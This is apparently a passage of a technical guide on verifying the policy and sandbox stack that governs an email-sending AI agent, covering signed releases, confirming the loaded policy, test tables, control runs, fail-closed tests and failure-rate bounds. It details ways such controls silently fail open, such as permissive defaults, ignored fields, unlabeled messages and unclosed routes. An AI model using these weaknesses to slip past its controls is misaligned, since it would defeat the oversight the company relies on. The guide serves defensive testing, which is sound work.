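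A user can also check for exposed credentials, which are easy to overlook. Microsoft's *Tutorial 25 — Security Hardening* uses Gitleaks, a program that searches code for passwords and keys, and a company can run it on the agent's folders too. The tutorial also recommends storing secrets in a dedicated manager instead of configuration files or environment variables. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* issues new credentials for each sandbox or call while the agent runs, so a stolen credential stops working sooner.

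OpenAI advises companies to include retrieved content and tool responses in the security model, because both can influence what an agent does. The list should therefore also cover what the email agent reads, such as messages from strangers and shared files.

The company can then try something harmless through each route it meant to close. For example, it could have the host run a command that prints the date, and try to connect from the sandbox to a test server it owns. Both attempts should fail. If either succeeds, the company should close that route before testing the email tools.

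### The installed release

A package's signature shows who signed the file and whether it has changed since. Build provenance is a signed record of the source code and the automated process that produced the file. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 26 — SBOM Generation and Artifact Signing*, the Agent Governance Toolkit signs Python packages with Sigstore and .NET packages with ESRP, Microsoft's signing service. The tutorial also includes a release process that records provenance and lists each package's components.

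A user can check provenance with GitHub's command-line tool:

```sh
gh attestation verify package.whl --repo microsoft/agent-governance-toolkit
```

According to GitHub's *gh attestation verify*, the command checks the signatures, the identity of the process that built the file, and whether the record matches that file. Microsoft's tutorial uses `--owner microsoft`, which accepts any repository that Microsoft owns rather than one specific repository.

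The verification tool also needs to be up to date. The command used to succeed if a file had any signed record, even just a list of components. It now looks for provenance by default, a change announced in GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025).

The check itself is worth testing. If a user changes one byte in a copy of the package and runs the command again, the command should fail. This takes little effort and guards against the kind of bug described in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Aiir package* (2026), where several verification and policy checks could report success without enforcing anything. The publisher found the problem in an internal review and fixed it in version 1.7.0.

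Valid provenance doesn't make a package safe. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how an attacker got code into the release process of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious packages. Their provenance was valid and named the correct repository and process. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* also warns that provenance records don't guarantee security. Unless a release fixes an urgent flaw, a company could wait a few days before installing it, in case other users discover a problem.

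After choosing a release, the company should pin its exact version and the cryptographic hash of each file. The package name isn't enough, since Microsoft once published an unofficial preview of the toolkit under the name it now uses for signed releases.

Some parts of the email agent's stack may not come from a signed package. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, which builds an ACS host for an email tool, the user installs ACS from a copy of the source code. The host also needs a separate program, `opa`, to evaluate Rego rules. The company should record which source revision it used and verify `opa` separately.

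### The policy that is running

Even if a policy file is correct, the host may be using a different policy. For example, Microsoft's *Testing Guide* has the reader save a policy that bans a tool called `execute_shell` as `my-policy.yaml`. The next code sample creates a different policy in code, without opening that file, and shows that the host refuses `execute_shell`. A reader could easily conclude that the host is using the saved file.

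The file's layout can cause a similar problem. Microsoft's May draft for the older engine puts `rules` and `defaults` at the top level of a policy file. Microsoft's *Tutorial* on chaos testing puts them under `spec`, and the Testing Guide uses a third layout. In the Microsoft draft, all the top-level fields are optional, the loader silently ignores fields it doesn't recognise, and the default action is allow. A loader that followed the draft would therefore find no rules in either of the other two files and allow everything. The installed version may support all three layouts, but the company should test the layout it uses.

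Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* recommends running `agt doctor`, which checks whether the components have started properly, and `agt audit`, which lists the loaded policies and looks for permissive defaults. Both commands should run on the same machine and under the same account as the agent, since a developer's laptop may have different files.

A simple way to confirm the policy is to put a version number in the reason for a denial:

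```rego
default verdict := {
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "recipient_not_approved_v7"
}
```

If the running host refuses a test message with this reason, it has loaded version 7. If it gives the old reason, someone has updated the file but not the host.

The policy must also apply to the right agent. The toolkit's Python and .NET packages gave agents identifiers that started with `did:mesh:`, while the TypeScript, Rust and Go packages used `did:agentmesh:`. A rule written for one prefix didn't match agents with the other. Microsoft planned to remove the difference in version 4.0, but a company with agents written in several languages should test one agent in each language.

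If the agent runs in OpenShell, the company also has to check the sandbox's modes, particularly that network rules block requests instead of only logging them. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell replaces an invalid policy file on disk with a restrictive default. That default, rather than the company's own policy, could be the reason a message is refused, so the company also needs to see a permitted action succeed.

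### Sixty test cases

The plain-language limits give the expected verdict for each combination of recipient and content:

| Recipients | Ordinary text | Customer data | Salary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company addresses only | Allow | Ask a manager | Deny |
| Outside addresses only | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Both | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Missing or unreadable | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Four classes of recipient, three data labels and five tools make 60 cases. The correct verdict is allow in five, ask in five and deny in 50. A stack that denied everything would get 50 right, or 83%, so the company should report accuracy separately for each correct verdict.

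The classes reduce an unlimited number of possible messages to a manageable table, but each class needs well-chosen examples. "Missing or unreadable" should include an absent recipient field, an empty list and a number where the address should be. The empty list matters because the earlier "every" rule allows it. A call to a tool that no rule mentions doesn't fit in the table, so the company should test that separately.

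A user can quickly try rules before installing them with a simulator, such as rogerchappel's AgentPermit, or with Open Policy Agent's test command, but neither tests the host. AgentPermit only reads policies in its own format, so the company would need Open Policy Agent's command for its Rego rules.

To check its stack, a company should use the host, agent framework and mail server it plans to deploy, but replace the model with a script that proposes each test call. The test messages should contain invented data, and every outside address should belong to a mailbox the company controls.

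A vendor's sample can't replace these tests. *Tutorial 55* checks one permitted message, one that needs redaction and one the policy should deny. Its policy denies addresses at `example.net` and allows everything else by default. A company that copied it and changed only the domain name would block one outside domain and permit all the others. The "outside addresses only" row would catch this if the test used a second outside domain.

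Testing inputs that match more than one rule can reveal other mistakes. In the tutorial's policy, a message to `example.net` that also contains a tracking token matches both the denial rule and the redaction rule. Rego reports an error when two rules give different answers for the same value, and ACS should then deny the call because the check failed. Denial is the correct verdict, but here it results from the error instead of the denial rule, so a test should compare the reason as well as the verdict.

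### Did the message arrive?

Microsoft's audit trail records only attempts and verdicts, so the policy engine's log is not enough to show that the stack blocked a message. The tool's return value can also be misleading, as in *Tutorial 55*, where the `send_email` function returns `"sent": True` without contacting a mail server.

Each test message should have a unique code in its subject line, such as `TEST-0417`. After the attempt, the tester searches for that code in the outside mailbox, the mail server's records and the sent-mail folder. The tester also has to check the file's permissions for `share_file` and the outside calendar for `invite_to_meeting`. The host should record the same code next to each verdict, because the engine's telemetry omits message content by default.

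Comparing the log with the mailbox helps to locate a fault. For a message to an outside address, the possible results are:

| Log | Outside mailbox | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Empty | The stack blocked the message, if the control run described below succeeds |
| Deny | Message arrived | The host ignored the verdict, or the message left by another route |
| Allow | Empty | The rule is wrong, but something else stopped the message |
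| Allow | Message arrived | The rule is wrong, or the host supplied the wrong facts |
| No entry | Message arrived | The call never reached the engine |
| No entry | Empty | The test probably never ran |

Mail can take time to arrive, so an empty mailbox after five seconds is weak evidence that the forbidden message was blocked. After the agent tries to send that message, the tester can send a normal one to the same mailbox from another account. If the normal message arrives, the mailbox is working, but it is still sensible to wait longer than the slowest message took in earlier tests.

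### The same test without the policy

A forbidden message might fail to arrive because the test server can't send mail outside the company, the address has a typo or the script never made the call. To rule out these explanations, the tester can do a control run with the same host, tool, message and mailbox but a policy that allows everything. The message should now arrive.

If it arrives in the control run and stops arriving when the tester restores the policy, the policy very probably blocked it. If it doesn't arrive in the control run either, the test gives no evidence about the policy.

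The company should do a control run for each of the email agent's 55 cases in which the expected verdict is deny or ask. In 15 of these, the recipient is missing or unreadable, so the email will probably fail at the mail server even without a policy. Those 15 cases can still show whether the engine returns the right verdict, but only the other 40 can show that the stack prevented a delivery.

The permissive policy is dangerous if it reaches the real agent, so the control run needs a separate copy of the system, with test credentials, invented data and no connection except to the test mail server. Afterwards, the tester should restore the real policy and try sending a forbidden message again to check that the policy is active.

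### Breaking the stack's parts

Ordinary tests rarely check whether a control stack fails closed. EPIC28 (2026), which sells a gate for agents' tool calls, found three ways its own product could let calls through after a failure. It calls this the most common structural defect in such tools and says demonstrations and unit tests don't reveal it. EPIC28 has an interest in making the problem look common, but its admission about its own product is believable.

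Microsoft's chaos-testing tutorial covers slow or failing tools, conflicting policies and exhausted call limits. It doesn't cover a failure of the policy engine, the evidence provider or the approval service, so a company using the stack has to test those itself.

A test of how the stack handles a broken engine should use a message that the stack would normally send. If the tester sends a forbidden message and the engine is still running despite the attempt to break it, the engine will block the message, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the stack handles the failure safely. An ordinary message to Priya avoids this mistake because a working engine would allow it.

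| Part | How to break it in the test system | Test message | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Make `opa` unavailable to the host | Ordinary text to Priya | Nothing arrives, and the reason starts with `runtime_error:` |
| Data for the engine | Point `tool_name_from` at a field that doesn't exist | Ordinary text to Priya | Same |
| Evidence provider | Stop the classifier | Ordinary text to Priya | Nothing arrives |
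| Approval service | Stop it before a manager can answer | Customer data to Priya | Nothing arrives without approval, even after the service restarts |

The second test comes from *Tutorial 55*, which says ACS should respond with a runtime error and not allow the call. The tester should break one part at a time, repair it and confirm that the same message goes through before breaking the next. Otherwise a fault left over from the first test could make the later ones appear to pass.

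Each part can also fail by responding too slowly or returning an invalid answer. The tester can delay the classifier's answer past the host's time limit, then have it return a label the host doesn't recognize. These failures need separate tests from crashes because a host that handles a crash correctly may still treat a late or unrecognized answer as permission.

In the older toolkit format, a condition that refers to a missing field is false and causes no error. If the policy allows messages by default and denies those that the classifier labels as salary data, the ban doesn't apply to a message with no label. A rule that allows a message only when the label is "ordinary" avoids this problem.

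The company also has to check that approvals work when nothing is broken. Under Microsoft's May draft, turning on the general approval setting makes the default tool-call check refuse every call. A stack that refuses every call would pass any test in which nothing is supposed to arrive. The tester should therefore approve one message containing invented customer data and confirm that exactly that message arrives, once. They should then refuse a second message, leave a third unanswered, and confirm that neither arrives.

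### How many runs are enough?

A deterministic engine gives the same result each time, so running the 60 cases a thousand times would add almost nothing. Testing different recipients, different tools and malformed inputs would be more useful. Mutation testing can show which mistakes in the rules the cases would miss, and a solver can search for unwanted requests that the rules would allow but nobody thought to test.

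Repetition is useful for the whole agent, since its model may respond differently each time. Suppose the company gives the agent 300 varied requests, chosen to resemble its normal work, and no forbidden message arrives. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

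$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 runs, *p* is about 1%. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of runs:

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or zero. But if the agent handles 200 requests a day, a rate of 1% would mean two forbidden messages a day, so 300 clean runs may not be enough for an agent with access to salary data.

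This figure measures the model and the control stack together. If the model proposed a forbidden message in only 30 of the 300 runs, the policy was tested only 30 times. The upper bound on how often the policy lets such a message through is then 9.5%, not 1%. The company should count how many forbidden messages the model proposes as well as how many are delivered.

The runs also have to be reasonably independent. Running ten emails 30 times each makes 300 runs, but may reveal little more about how the stack handles unfamiliar emails than running each email once. Emails that vary in sender, topic, length and instructions give better evidence.

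The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. It doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing a message until it works, because those messages aren't a random sample of emails from the company's normal work. The company therefore needs a separate test by people trying to defeat the stack.

### Repeating the checks

Any change to the model, a tool, the host or the policy can invalidate earlier results. A new model may propose different calls, and even a small policy edit can weaken a rule that the company didn't mean to change.

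Open Security Architecture recommends testing tool updates in a staging environment, a copy of the real system, before using them in production. The email company could test every kind of change this way. Its 60 cases, control runs and failure tests can all run automatically, so it may as well run all of them for each change. The 300 runs of the whole agent cost more because they use a real model, but the company should repeat them too, since an edited policy or tool description can change how the agent behaves.

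The company needs a record of the model version, package hashes, tool lists and policy version from the last successful test so it can tell when something has changed. Microsoft's May draft recommends checking each tool against a registered hash. In strict mode, the host blocks any tool without a registered hash. Checking is harder for a tool on another company's server, where the code can change without notice. A daily test message to the company's outside mailbox would catch some of these changes, though a permission could be wrong for up to a day before anyone noticed.

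If a test fails after an upgrade, the company should block the agent's outgoing mail until it has fixed the problem or restored the last version that passed. NVIDIA's model includes a way to roll back the runtime, the connectors and the policy. Restoring an old version can bring back security flaws that the upgrade fixed, so the company should check the release notes first and repeat the tests afterwards.

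### Who can supply the evidence

Some of the evidence can come from the publisher, but most of it has to come from the company.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The package came from the publisher and nobody altered it | A valid signature, provenance from the expected repository and a matching hash | The publisher provides the records, and the company checks them |
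| The package contains no malicious code or serious flaw | Review of the source code and the release process | Independent auditors, with the publisher's help |
| The engine applies rules as documented | Tests with known answers, and proofs where they exist | The publisher and independent researchers |
| The rules match the company's limits | Expected verdicts that someone wrote before seeing the rules | The people in the company who set the limits |
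| The running host uses the intended policy | The policy's version in a live denial, and a permitted message that arrives | The company |
| The stack blocks forbidden messages | The 60 cases, checks of the outside mailbox and control runs | The company |
| The agent has no unchecked route | A list of tools, connections and credentials, and a harmless attempt through each closed route | The company, preferably with an outside reviewer |
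| The stack refuses actions when a part fails | Tests that break each part in turn, using messages the stack would normally send | The company, and the publisher for its own components |
| Forbidden messages are rare in normal work | Several hundred varied runs of the whole agent, with a count of forbidden proposals | The company |
| The stack withstands a determined attacker | Attacks that testers adapt to this particular stack | Independent security testers |
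| The agent can still do its job | The share of normal tasks it completes with the policy on and off | The company's own users |
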